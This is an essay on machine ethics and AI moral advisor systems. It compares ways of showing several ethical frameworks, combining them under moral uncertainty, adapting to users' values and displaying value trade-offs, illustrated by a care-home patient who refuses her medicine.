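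People who read the utilitarian explanation were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing. They cannot have inferred this from the verdict alone, because the deontological robot had also permitted pulling the lever. The explanations therefore taught people something about how the robot reasons, which is close to the test of legibility that Baum and colleagues' work suggests. Contrasting the action with doing nothing made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because people supply the contrast themselves. The experiment used one new dilemma and simple principles, so it does not show that an aide could predict a robot's verdicts under double effect.

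Letting people repeat a question under different principles also carries the risk that they will keep asking until they get the answer they want. In Krarup and colleagues' example, a railway worker dislikes the do-no-harm answer, asks again under utilitarianism and gets approval to pull the lever. The explanation would look the same whether he had discovered that he takes a utilitarian view of trolley problems or had tried principles until one agreed with him.

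### Frameworks as layers of values

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which represents a moral outlook as ranked layers of values, without a separate formula for each principle. The system records whether each action promotes a value (1), demotes it (−1) or does neither (0), though designers can use a finer scale. It compares actions on the top layer first and moves down only if they tie. Within a layer, it can add up the scores for different values, with or without weights.

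Badea applies the layered approach to Hal, the diabetic from Bench-Capon's work on value-based argumentation. A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top layer and takes Carla's insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there. Taking or leaving the insulin helps one life and endangers the other, so the top layer is tied. Property rights in the layer below then break the tie, and Hal should not take the insulin. A reader can trace exactly how this decision was reached but may be surprised that it depended on property rights when lives were at stake.

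For the refusal, suppose a warning scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on autonomy, telling the supervisor scores 1 and −2, and leaving the matter scores −1 and 1. If preventing harm is alone in the top layer, the warning ties with telling the supervisor, and the system chooses the warning because it scores higher on autonomy. If autonomy is alone in the top layer, the system chooses leaving the matter. If both values share a layer, the warning and leaving the matter each total 0, and the system returns both.

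Badea suggests that people can also use MARS in reverse, to find which outlooks lead to a given choice. An aide could enter "leave the matter" and learn that this fits an outlook that ranks autonomy at least as high as preventing harm. This would help her explain her decision to colleagues, but someone who had simply forgotten the dose could use the same explanation as an excuse. Badea reports that MARS can reproduce the results of several earlier systems, but not whether its explanations make sense to users. MARS also shows only differences in ranking, so a utilitarian and a Kantian who both put preventing harm first could get the same explanation even though they disagree about why harm matters.

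### Three verdicts on the refusal

HERA can show such differences if someone models the case. Suppose a designer assumes that a warning works by making the patient feel pressured, so that they take the dose and avoid the harm. Telling the supervisor works in the same way, but it also takes away some of the patient's privacy and interrupts the supervisor's work. The designer scores avoiding the harm as 5, suffering it as −5, the pressure as −1 and the supervisor's involvement as −1.

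| Principle | Warn the patient | Tell the supervisor | Leave the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted: its total of 4 is the highest | Forbidden: its total is 3 | Forbidden: its total is −5 |
| Double effect | Forbidden: pressure is the means to the benefit | Forbidden: so are pressure and the loss of privacy | Not applicable |
| Kantian formula | Permitted: the patient is a means, but the goal benefits her | Forbidden: the supervisor is a means, and the goal does not benefit her | Permitted: nobody is a means |

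In their summary table, Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as "not applicable" to refraining, on the grounds that doing nothing causes nothing. Elsewhere they call refraining permissible under double effect, but their definition, read strictly, would forbid it because the agent intends nothing good. A designer would have to resolve this inconsistency before showing the result to anyone.

Under all three principles, the robot should not go straight to the supervisor, but the principles differ on whether it should give the warning. That difference depends on one arrow in the model. If the patient takes the dose because the warning makes her reconsider the risk, and the pressure is only an unwelcome side effect, then double effect permits the warning and all three principles lead to the same recommendation. The difference between the frameworks therefore comes from an assumption about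 how this patient responds to warnings, which the aide may understand better than any designer.

The Kantian reason against telling the supervisor is also peculiar, because it concerns the supervisor, whom the robot uses without aiming at anything good for her. Most Kantians would object to telling her because the patient is a competent adult who has said no. The formula doesn't account for that objection, so they might accept the verdict but would not be satisfied with the reason.

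### Is agreement on the act enough?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people can often agree on a particular outcome while disagreeing, or remaining silent, about the theory behind it. He called these incompletely theorised agreements. For example, some people want the law to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling which reason is right, and by not pressing the question they also show respect for each other's deepest commitments. On this view, a screen that shows "all three frameworks advise a warning" may give the aide enough explanation.

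John Rawls set a higher standard with his idea of an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religious and moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own doctrine. He contrasted this with a truce that lasts only as long as no side is strong enough to break it. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democratic society, but on the much smaller scale of a ward, staff could have a similar consensus on a rule such as "warn the patient before reporting her" if each of them would keep to it for their own moral reasons.

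Agreement on the act is probably enough for one night, because the patient gets her warning whatever the reason, but it gives less guidance about the next patient. If telling the supervisor prevented much more harm than a warning, utilitarianism would favor telling the supervisor. The Kantian formula would no longer rule this out if the robot also aimed at something that benefited the supervisor. Neither change would satisfy double effect as long as the robot used the patient's loss of privacy as a means. An aide who had seen only three matching verdicts would not know which change mattered under which framework.

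Reasons also affect how people carry out the advice. Someone who warns the patient because of the medical risk will talk about the medicine, while someone who thinks the patient deserves notice before a report will talk about the report. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from one model, so if the designer misjudged how the patient responds to warnings, all three could be wrong.

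Sunstein's argument still counts against showing every theory in full each time. Colleagues who agree about a patient's care gain little from debating moral theory. They need the reasons when they stop agreeing or when someone asks them to justify their agreement.

### Combining frameworks into one ranking

When the frameworks disagree, the aide still has to do something. Some philosophers propose combining their verdicts in the way people combine uncertain forecasts. The idea is a response to moral uncertainty, which remains even when all the facts are known. (Lindner and colleagues use the same phrase for a robot's uncertainty about which outcomes people value, which is a different problem.)

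An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of the scores that the frameworks give it, weighted by one's credence in each framework, or how likely one thinks it is to be correct. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss the method at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose the aide has a credence of 0.6 in framework A, which scores the warning at 10 and leaving the matter at 0, and a credence of 0.4 in framework B, which scores the warning at 0 and leaving the matter at 10.

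Warn: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The warning has the highest score. But if B's scores run from 0 to 20, leaving the matter scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is higher than the warning's 6, even though B's scores still put the options in the same order and keep the same proportions.

No neutral fact determines which scale is right. Under framework A, one harm can be twice as bad as another, and under framework B, one intrusion on autonomy can be twice as bad as another, but neither framework includes a rate for converting its units into the other's. Two moral theories may not measure any common quantity, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, which both measure temperature. Closely related theories are easier to compare. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count can use human welfare as a shared unit, but a theory about welfare and a theory about using people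 as means have no such unit.

#### Variance normalisation

A common reply is to give every framework's scores the same spread. The system divides each framework's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they lie from their average. Scores of 10 and 0 have a standard deviation of 5, and scores of 20 and 0 have one of 10, so both pairs become 2 and 0. Doubling B's scale then has no effect, and the warning wins by 1.2 to 0.8.

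This treats the frameworks equally, but it has two drawbacks. When there are only two options, a framework under which they barely differ gets as much influence as one under which the wrong choice would be a disaster. The result can also depend on options nobody wants. Suppose the system adds the option of cancelling all the patient's medicines, which scores −40 under A and 5 under B. A's standard deviation rises to about 21.6 and B's falls to about 4.1. The warning now scores about 0.28 and leaving the matter about 0.98, so the advice flips even though no one would consider the new option.

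Kyle Bogosian, who proposed this approach for machines in 2017, would calculate the spread over a broad, representative set of actions instead of only the few being considered. Some choices could then count as minor under a framework. But someone has to choose that set, and the choice also affects the advice.

Scoring options is also a problem for frameworks that only rank them. Bogosian's method scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The Kantian verdicts in the table would become 1 for the warning, 1 for leaving the matter and −2 for telling the supervisor. The prohibition on telling the supervisor becomes a loss of points, which a large enough benefit under another framework could outweigh. A Kantian would object that a prohibition cannot be outweighed in this way.

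#### A moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each framework has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be right. Framework A would have 60 of 100 seats and B would have 40. The delegates bargain and then vote. To stop A from winning everything, Bostrom has them negotiate as if an option's share of the votes were its chance of being chosen, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives A's delegates a reason to trade, so they might let B have its way whenever someone refuses a vitamin tablet in return for a warning whenever someone refuses a blood thinner.

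The delegates do not need a common unit, because each only has to know which issues matter most under its own framework. The outcome still depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no neutral way to choose those either. The outcome is also awkward to explain. A faithful explanation of why the robot ignored a refused vitamin tablet might be that B's delegates gave way on blood thinners. That describes a deal about other patients and gives this patient no reason that concerns her.

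### A combined model and Delphi

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built and tested a system that maximises expected choiceworthiness. They trained three language models on parts of ETHICS, the collection of labelled examples behind the neuro-symbolic governor described earlier. For utilitarianism, one model estimates well-being. For deontology, another estimates the probability that an act is permissible. For virtue ethics, the third picks the character trait that best fits the act, and the system scores the act by how positive that word is. The system gives all three frameworks equal credence because a survey of philosophers found roughly equal support for them. Because representative actions are hard to select, it normalises over only the options at hand, so it has the problems described above.

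Three doctoral students in philosophy judged the combined system and Delphi on 20 pairs of sentences. Delphi, released in 2021, was trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. It answers a question with a single verdict and does not refer to any ethical theory. Four of the pairs gave too little context to assess. On the other 16, the students agreed with the combined system on 14 and with Delphi on 13, which is no real difference.

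They were then asked which system would help someone think through a moral question. All three said neither would help experts in ethics. For non-experts, two said neither would help, and one preferred the combined system because it drew on several positions. Those who answered "neither" all explained that deliberation needs reasons, which neither system provides.

Takeshita and colleagues had expected that seeing what each theory recommended might itself work as a kind of explanation. The students' answers suggest instead that "utilitarianism: warn; deontology: leave" just gives two verdicts in place of one. Three students are too few to settle the matter, and the test included no real dilemmas, where a second perspective might help most. But Byrnes and Robinson made the same complaint about clinical software, and it applies to any display of labels and scores. As a remedy, Takeshita and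 colleagues propose sentence templates, such as one stating that an action is better because it has higher utility. Ideally, an account of why its utility is higher would follow, since only that part would tell an aide anything about her patient.

### Who chooses the frameworks?

So far, designers have mostly chosen which principles to show, and for practical reasons. Lindner and colleagues picked their three original principles because these gave different verdicts on their three dilemmas. That is sensible for a demonstration, but it doesn't show what a patient or an aide believes. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, lists HERA among hybrid systems with no specified hierarchy of theories. Even without a hierarchy, the display is not neutral, because readers may count verdicts. Among the six principles in the work on action plans, utilitarianism and three versions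 of do-no-harm are all consequentialist. An aide who saw four verdicts against two could mistake this for broad agreement, when the designers had just included more versions of one idea.

Surveys of philosophers are not a neutral source either. Takeshita and colleagues' figures cover three families of theory from Western philosophy and leave out role ethics, which would be the most natural framework for some patients and staff. Role ethics can be built into a machine. In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied how robots affect honesty when their advice draws on Confucian role ethics, duty or virtue. Someone also has to choose which frameworks to include when a chatbot answers from several perspectives.

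A care home could let staff, patients and families choose which ethical considerations the interface shows, then publish the list with its reasons for leaving others out. The home would still have to exclude some views, such as the view that patients of a certain religion should get less care. Any procedure requires that judgment, but publishing the list lets people object to it.

### What virtue ethics and particularism lose as rules

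Some frameworks are missing because they are hard to program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a prominent view that nobody can codify the considerations relevant to moral reasoning. Virtue ethicists often hold this view. Aristotle's practical wisdom comes from experience, and it shows as much in when and how a person acts as in what she chooses. Takeshita and colleagues' system reduces this to the pleasantness of a word. The same warning may be called "frank" from one nurse and "tactless" from another, and an honest aide needs to know how to be frank without being tactless.

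An explanation based on rules can give the wrong reason for the right action. Lindner and Möllney cite a well-known example by the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. The friend hopes to hear that the visitor cares about her, so "I came because visiting you does no harm" would be a strange thing to tell her. Similarly, an advisor that recommends sitting with the patient for ten minutes because this breaks no prohibition would give good advice, but its reason would not be a kind person's reason.

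Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, go further and hold that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. The patient's promise to her daughter to take her pills may be a reason to remind her of it, but not if the daughter extracted the promise by threatening to stop visiting. To accommodate this, the weights in MARS can be changed with the situation, as Badea suggests. But someone then has to decide how the weights should change, and a particularist denies that any general rule could determine that.

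A system could still show particular facts without a rule. Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* distinguishes considerations that justify an act from those that explain why it has its moral features. "Missing this dose could cause a clot" may justify a warning even to someone who accepts no general principle about harm. A particularist aide could use that sentence and ignore the name of the framework above it. She would be less able to predict the system's advice about the next patient, as she would expect if particularism is true.

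### How a realist and a relativist would defend the display

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist believes that at most one of two contradictory answers about the refusal can be right, but she can still support showing several frameworks because she does not know which answer that is. Seeing several frameworks protects the aide from overconfidence in one of them and gives the aide the best arguments on each side, much as a doctor might report that specialists disagree. Credences make sense to the realist because she thinks there is a truth for them to be about. She would remove a framework from the screen once she had good enough grounds to think it false.

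Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a framework, such as a culture's or a person's. On this view, the separate verdicts may all be correct, each by its own standard. The display shows the aide how her decision looks to people who hold other standards, including the patient. Expected choiceworthiness is of little use to relativists because it relies on credences about which framework is correct, and they deny that any single framework is. A relativist could accept the moral parliament as a way to reach a compromise, but its seats would then represent people rather than probabilities.

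The realist and the relativist would also choose different frameworks. The realist wants the ones most likely to be true, so a survey of philosophers gives her a little evidence. The relativist wants the ones that the people involved hold, so the system would have to ask the patient and the aide.

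## Should the system adapt to its user's own ethical views?

Patients and aides could tell a system what they value, but most people have never had to put their ethical views into words. Someone who doesn't know the term "consequentialist" can't say whether they are one, so designers have tried less direct ways of learning users' views.

With a questionnaire, the user rates general statements, such as that the greater good can justify harming an innocent person. This is quick, and psychologists can check whether the answers are consistent, but agreement with a general statement does little to determine what the system should advise in a particular case. With sample dilemmas, the user judges described cases and the software infers the values behind the judgments. These cases are closer to the decisions the system will advise on, although a poor selection can distort the result. Guy Kahane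 and colleagues, who published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018, distinguish a willingness to harm some people in order to help more from an equal concern for everyone's welfare. Someone who would never push a man off a bridge may still give much of her income to strangers, and a test made up only of trolley problems would not detect her concern for their welfare.

Users can also pick an ethical theory from a list, which suits moral philosophers and people with a settled religious code. Or the system can ask a question only when two values conflict in a real case. The aide would then answer about a patient she knows, but she might be tired at the end of a long shift.

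### A file for each user's theory

Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, argue that a machine built on one ethical theory will act against the views of everyone who holds another. They designed Genet ("general ethical theory"), which stores a theory in a few kilobytes of XML, a text format that software can read, so a machine could load a different file for each person.

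Genet starts from a template of what any theory must specify. Designers fill it in to create a base theory, which each user then adjusts to make a personal version. Rautenbach and Keet wrote four base theories: utilitarianism, Kantianism, egoism, and a Christian divine command theory, on which an act is right if God wills it. Each theory's file records whether consequences decide what is right, whose interests count (humans, other animals, nature or other sentient beings), and a list of principles. The utilitarian file has five principles, one for each human need in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Users may delete principles from this list but not add any, so someone who doesn't value love can remove that principle.

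In one Genet setting, the user states, as a percentage, how much a request should count when the person making it is drunk, medicated or grieving. Rautenbach and Keet discuss Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already drunk when she asks her care robot for more alcohol. At 100%, the robot would treat her request like any other. An aide who chose a low figure would be telling the system to give less weight to a refusal from a patient on strong painkillers. Genet only stores the number, and whoever builds the machine decides how to use it.

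Matching users to stored ethical theories is harder than storing the theories. Rautenbach and Keet sketch a search in which a user who cares more about intentions than consequences rules out utilitarianism and egoism. If she also doesn't believe in God, only Kantianism is left, though she might disagree with most of what Kant wrote. Kantianism also has more than one reading, and a user who picks "Kantian" from a menu gets the one the programmer preferred. In Genet's version of the trolley problem, Kantianism forbids diverting the trolley because that would use the worker on the side track as a means. Under the narrower of Lindner and Bentzen's two definitions, he is not a means, so the bystander may divert it.

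Genet's principles also have no exceptions, because Rautenbach and Keet fear that one exception leads to another until the principle is useless. They accept that a longer list of principles will produce more conflicts. But principles in Genet have no weight or rank, so a file with both "prevent harm" and "respect refusals" does not settle what to do about the patient's medicine.

### Three prototypes and twenty users

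In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Seakgwa (2024) studied how a user without training in philosophy could find the right file, and built three prototypes. The first used 34 questions from published psychological scales. The second presented 31 short scenarios and scored users on values such as care, fairness and loyalty. The third asked users to read thought experiments and choose which of four moral principles they would apply to each, then counted their choices.

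Turning scores into a label took some guesswork. Seakgwa first tried the average from earlier research as the scenario prototype's cut-off for utilitarianism, but lowered it because it produced implausibly few utilitarians in testing. The label therefore depends partly on an expectation about how many utilitarians there should be.

Forty people started the study and 20 finished. Of those who finished, 17 were computer science students and three belonged to an online group for philosophers. On a standard usability scale, where 68 is the usual mark for an acceptable product, the questionnaire prototype averaged 79 among its three users, the scenario prototype 71 among nine, and the thought-experiment prototype 73 among eight.

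Seakgwa checked the labels by asking users how far they agreed with plain descriptions of each theory and having them judge seven new cases. The results often did not match the labels. One user whom the questionnaire prototype labelled a utilitarian scored 90% for divine command theory on the new cases and 56% for utilitarianism. Of 24 comparisons between the prototypes' scores and these checks, only two were statistically significant, and one of those was based on three people.

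Seakgwa describes the prototypes as equally inaccurate, but the study could not have shown this. By Seakgwa's own calculation, even the groups of eight and nine were large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9 or more, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The figures for all 20 users are more informative. Agreement with the description of utilitarianism had almost no relation to utilitarian judgments on the cases (−0.04), and the same was true of deontology (0.04). The correlation was 0.44 for egoism and 0.67 for divine command theory, which most of the 20 users seem to have rejected outright.

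Seakgwa thinks the most likely explanation is that people who are not philosophers have no single preferred theory. Kahane and colleagues had found small but significant correlations in a study of 960 participants and similarly concluded that ordinary people have broad moral tendencies. The Cape Town results fit this view, but a poor set of test cases could also explain them. Nobody had validated the seven cases beforehand, and at most two of them concerned utilitarianism.

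Seakgwa suggests that future tools try assigning a theory's label only when the user's score for that theory exceeds a threshold by a set margin. The system could tell everyone else that it has no label for them, which would be more honest and might be the usual result.

### How people chose who should get a kidney

A system could skip the theories and record how much each consideration matters to its user. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind this approach by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewees discussed which facts about patients should matter, chose between patients in three pairs, and explained their choices. The patients differed in factors such as the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, dependents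 and criminal record.

People interpreted the same fact about a patient differently. Many favoured patients with dependents because more people would benefit, while others thought this unfair to people without children. One interviewee cared only whether a patient had any dependents, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Some people treated time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, and others treated it as a fair place in the queue. Some counted past drinking because it might predict how the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for it. People with these two reasons could give past drinking the same weight and still disagree about a patient who has been sober for ten years.

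The interviewees also decided in different ways. Some ignored small differences and then chose by the feature they cared about most, while others gave each patient points. On the two pairs of patients that everyone saw, they split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. Four people changed their minds about what mattered as they talked. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. When the researchers described five decision strategies, many interviewees said that weighing features came closest to their own, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

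The interviews probably overstate how unsettled people are, because the two shared pairs came from an earlier study in which many participants changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. People's accounts of their own reasoning may also be wrong, but a system that asks users for their weights relies on the same kind of self-knowledge.

### Why one set of weights is not enough

A model with one set of weights recommends the patient with the highest weighted total. If it counts dependents, it adds the same amount for each one, so it cannot represent the view of an interviewee who cared only whether a patient had any. A designer can fix this by recording whether a patient has dependents instead of how many, but only if the designer knows that this user needs it.

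Decision shortcuts are harder to accommodate. Another interviewee compared the years of life gained and considered dependents only if the difference was small, say five years or less.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

A and B are close, so B gets the kidney because of the dependent. B and C are also close, so C gets it over B. But A and C are eight years apart, so A gets it over C. No set of weights can reproduce these choices, because B would need a higher total than A, C than B, and A than C. Any other formula that gives each patient a single score would fail for the same reason.

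It isn't obvious that a system should reproduce its user's ethical views. Someone who saw this circle might decide that her shortcut was a mistake, and then advice based on an accurate model of her reasoning would be bad. Keswani and colleagues want models that leave out random slips but keep the rules people have thought about. Here the rule itself causes the trouble, and only the user can decide whether to keep it.

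Keswani and colleagues still favour a separate model for each person. They suggest combining rules with weights, for example by using weights when the rules give no answer. They also suggest adding short interviews to the surveys that designers normally use. The same caution applies to weights estimated from choice experiments with experts. For the aide, "harm 0.6, autonomy 0.4" may summarise her past decisions fairly but leave out that she ignores trivial harms altogether, or that she gives little weight to a refusal until she has checked that the patient understood the question.

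### Values that change

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, think there is a more basic problem than the choice of model. They use existing psychology research to criticise Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which they say assumes that each user has one stable set of values to enter.

According to research cited by Liu and colleagues, people judge partly by values they have learned to attach to actions themselves and partly by estimating outcomes. The balance between the two shifts with experience, time and the difficulty of the task, so the same person may judge similar cases differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no moment when a user is free of bias and can enter her "true" values. Events also change people's values, and a user may notice the change only after she has acted on outdated advice.

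People also hold competing values, and a user's values can clash with the advisor's built-in rules. For example, a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses. People hold lay theories about morality that don't match their own judgments. They tend to think that praise and blame work alike, yet blame seems to depend more on causation, intention and the size of the harm, and praise more on motive. If a user asked an advisor to help her assign praise and blame by the same standard, its advice would follow her theory but keep clashing with her reactions.

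This is good evidence that moral judgments vary, but weaker evidence that the variation is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues regard the variation as necessary because people have to respond to new situations. Sometimes they are clearly right, as when an aide learns to take refusals more seriously after seeing a colleague humiliate a patient. But if she takes refusals less seriously at five in the morning, she would probably want an advisor to point it out. Psychology alone cannot settle which changes are improvements, but she could often tell for herself if the screen showed that tonight's answer differs from last month's.

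The objection is therefore strongest against a profile that a user fills in once and never sees again. Liu and colleagues argue that an advisor able to follow every shift in a person's priorities would have to predict them in all situations, and might as well be called artificial general intelligence. But a system that can ask users about their priorities has far less to predict.

### Asking when no option is good enough

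Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, propose a way for software to detect when it should ask its user. In their example, a household wants to run its washing machine when the power grid is so strained that doing so could require a coal plant. The software learns a score for how well each action serves each value, here comfort and ecology, and divides it by the best score attainable. The user sets a minimum percentage for each value. An action is acceptable if it meets every minimum, and the situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable.

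Suppose the software gave these scores to the options in the refusal case:

| Option | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 70% | 60% |
| Tell the supervisor | 80% | 30% |
| Leave the matter | 20% | 100% |

An aide whose minimums are 60% for preventing harm and 50% for autonomy has one acceptable option, the warning. A colleague whose minimums are 60% and 80% has no acceptable option, so for her the same refusal is a dilemma. Tassella and colleagues intend this, because they want the user's own standards to determine what counts as a dilemma.

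The interface would then explain the conflict and help her settle it. She could choose from the available options, perhaps after the software has removed any that another option beats on every value. She could also rank her values in advance, or the software could infer her preferences from questionnaires or by watching her daily life. Choosing on the spot is the easiest method to build, but it requires the most effort from her. Constant observation, the most intrusive method, requires the least. Tassella and colleagues do not say which method is best, and they report no test with users. They also suggest showing her afterwards what another choice would have led to, so that she can reconsider her minimums.

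The formula fails to detect some real conflicts. An aide with minimums of 20% and 50% would find both options acceptable, giving the warning and leaving the matter. The software would then report no dilemma, although she still has to trade harm against autonomy. Tassella and colleagues' informal definition includes choices between equally satisfying options, but their formula covers only situations in which every option falls short. An aide who sets all her minimums near zero would hardly ever be asked a question. Designers could fix this by having the software also ask whenever two acceptable options favour different values.

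Someone still has to set the minimums, so the method only partly avoids the problem of changing values. But a wrong minimum usually makes the system ask a needless question or skip a necessary one, whereas a wrong label such as "utilitarian" affects every piece of advice.

### Personal advice or general advice?

A designer has to decide whose views count before a system can adapt to them. Rautenbach and Keet require each Genet file to name the person or group on whose behalf the machine reasons. They describe a smart home that detects a husband abusing his wife. It may call the police if it reasons on behalf of the family, but might not if it reasons on behalf of the husband.

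In the care home, the aide is the user, but the decision is about the patient's body. If the advice followed each aide's ethical theory, the patient might get a warning on Monday and be left alone on Tuesday, although nothing about her had changed. This is a strong reason not to personalise verdicts in an institution. The concern matters much less when people want advice about their own lives, such as how much to give to charity.

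A personalised advisor may also repeat its user's prejudices. Liu and colleagues expect people to follow advice that suits them and reject the rest. Software that learned from those reactions would offer people more of what they already like, which Liu and colleagues call "self-reinforcing cheerleading". An aide who thinks old people refuse medicine out of stubbornness would get an advisor that ignores their refusals, and its advice might look more objective than her own opinion.

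Giubilini and Savulescu would reply that people revise their principles when they see what those principles imply. That can happen if the software applies the user's stated principles to cases she hasn't considered. It is much less likely if the software has learned to match her reactions, because its advice will then rarely surprise her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tests how people respond to advisors built from their own value profiles.

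A general advisor doesn't simply repeat the user's own views, but it imposes someone else's. Liu and colleagues point out that even minimal rules favor some principles over others, and that simple rules can give the wrong answer. "Avoid all violence", for instance, would forbid tackling an armed attacker. They are more hopeful about an advisor for clinicians, who already learn Beauchamp and Childress's four principles in training. But patients don't have this training, and Liu and colleagues claim a consensus on the principles only for the United States and other Western countries. Someone would also have to rank the principles when they conflict, such as when a patient refuses treatment.

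These objections count more against adapting the verdict than against adapting the explanation. A care home could have one policy for all its patients, and the screen could show how it compares with each user's views: "The home's policy is to warn the patient first. You have said that you put autonomy first, which would favour leaving the matter." The aide learns what the policy is and where she disagrees with it. She can depart from it for a reason she can state, or ask the manager to change it, and the patient's treatment no longer depends on which aide's profile the software has loaded.

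### If moral knowledge cannot be codified

One argument applies both to personal advisors, which use one user's values, and to general advisors, which use everyone's. Its premises are that an advisor needs moral knowledge that someone has codified (set down in advance as rules or weights) and that nobody can codify moral knowledge completely. If the argument works, neither kind of advisor can give good moral advice.

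The claim that moral knowledge is hard to reduce to rules has serious support. Particularists accept it, and Liu and colleagues think particularism fits human psychology better than fixed principles do. Keswani and colleagues add that a rule-based model might need infeasibly many rules to handle every moral situation. But this evidence is about how people make moral judgments. People could judge in untidy ways even if morality itself followed a few simple rules, just as we can learn little about the laws of probability from most people's untidy reasoning about chance.

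The claim that an advisor needs codified knowledge is weaker. Software can learn from examples without anyone writing down rules, though its values are then harder to inspect. A system that leaves the decision to its user can also be useful without being complete, just as a first-aid manual helps people without covering every accident. Incomplete knowledge means only that the advisor will sometimes be wrong or have nothing relevant to offer, which is also true of an experienced nurse.

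The nurse, however, is more likely to notice when a case falls outside what she knows. Tassella and colleagues' test finds conflicts only between values that the software already represents. Suppose the patient refuses her capsule because it contains pork gelatine. Software that scores only harm and autonomy might rate the warning acceptable and recommend it without asking anything. The aide would learn the reason by asking the patient, and the pharmacist might be able to supply the same drug as a tablet. An advisor could avoid that mistake without a complete moral theory if it always prompted the aide to ask for the reason and let her record one that fits none of its categories.

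## How can a value trade-off be shown on a screen?

It is easy to add a box for recording the patient's reason, but harder to show how that reason weighs against the others, because every way of displaying a trade-off leaves something out. The same refusal can look like a close decision in one display and an easy one in another.

### Tables, bars and weights

The simplest display is a table with a row for each option and a column for each value. It lets an aide compare the options without accepting anyone's weighting of the values. If the table showed the care robot's duty vectors, she could quickly rule out telling the supervisor, because that option differs from a warning only in scoring worse on autonomy. The table does not show which column matters most, and a duty that hardly matters takes up as much of the screen as the risk of harm.

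To get a recommendation from the table, a system must combine the columns. Suppose it multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Harm has a weight of 2, the patient's good has a weight of 1, autonomy has a weight *a* set by the aide, and the remaining duties have a weight of 0.

Warn the patient: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + *a* × (−1) = 1 − *a*

Tell the supervisor: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + *a* × (−2) = 1 − 2*a*

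Leave the matter: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 + *a* × 0 = −1

The principle the real robot learned is not a set of weights, so attaching these totals to its advice would misrepresent how it decides.

Bars can show how much each value contributes to a total. If the aide sets *a* to 1.5, the warning gets a bar of 2 for harm, −1 for the patient's good and −1.5 for autonomy, which add up to −0.5. She can see at once that autonomy counts most against the warning. But each bar's length is a score (a prediction about the patient) multiplied by a weight (a judgment about what matters), so an aide who thinks the autonomy bar is too short cannot tell which of the two to dispute. Labelling the bar "1 degree of intrusion × 1.5" would show both, but it would make the screen busier.

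### The switching point

In the illustration, the warning and leaving the matter have the same total when 1 − *a* = −1, or *a* = 2. The advice changes at this weight, called the switching point.

| Weight of autonomy | Warn | Tell the supervisor | Leave the matter | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Warn |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 | Warn |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Tie between warning and leaving |
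| 3 | −2 | −5 | −1 | Leave |

The switching point is more useful to the aide than either total, because the totals mean nothing by themselves. At a weight of 1.5, they are −0.5 and −1. If the designer doubled every weight, they would become −1 and −2, and the gap between them would look twice as large although nothing about the patient had changed. The switching point would also double, but it would still equal the weight of harm. The screen can therefore show the result in words: "Warn her, unless a degree of autonomy matters more to you than a degree of harm."

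She can use that sentence without knowing her exact weight, because she only has to know whether it is above or below the switching point. The people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys could say which features mattered more to them but not by how much, so this may be about as much as a designer can ask of users. The switching point also shows when a disagreement affects the decision. Two aides with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 disagree about how much autonomy matters, but both would warn the patient, so they don't need to resolve the disagreement tonight.

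Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest something similar for hard clinical cases, where the right answer may be unclear. A tool could report that treatment should stop if certain factors count and continue if others do. They think this would help people disagree for reasons they can state.

A switching point still depends on all the other weights and scores. If harm has a weight of *h* and the patient's good has a weight of *g*, the advice changes at *a* = 2(*h* − *g*), so raising the weight of harm from 2 to 3 moves the switching point from 2 to 4. If an aide reversed the robot's puzzling scores for the patient's good, giving the warning 1 and leaving the matter −1, the switching point would rise to 6. A screen that shows only "2" makes the result look firmer than it is, so it should also name the weight or score that would move the switching point most.

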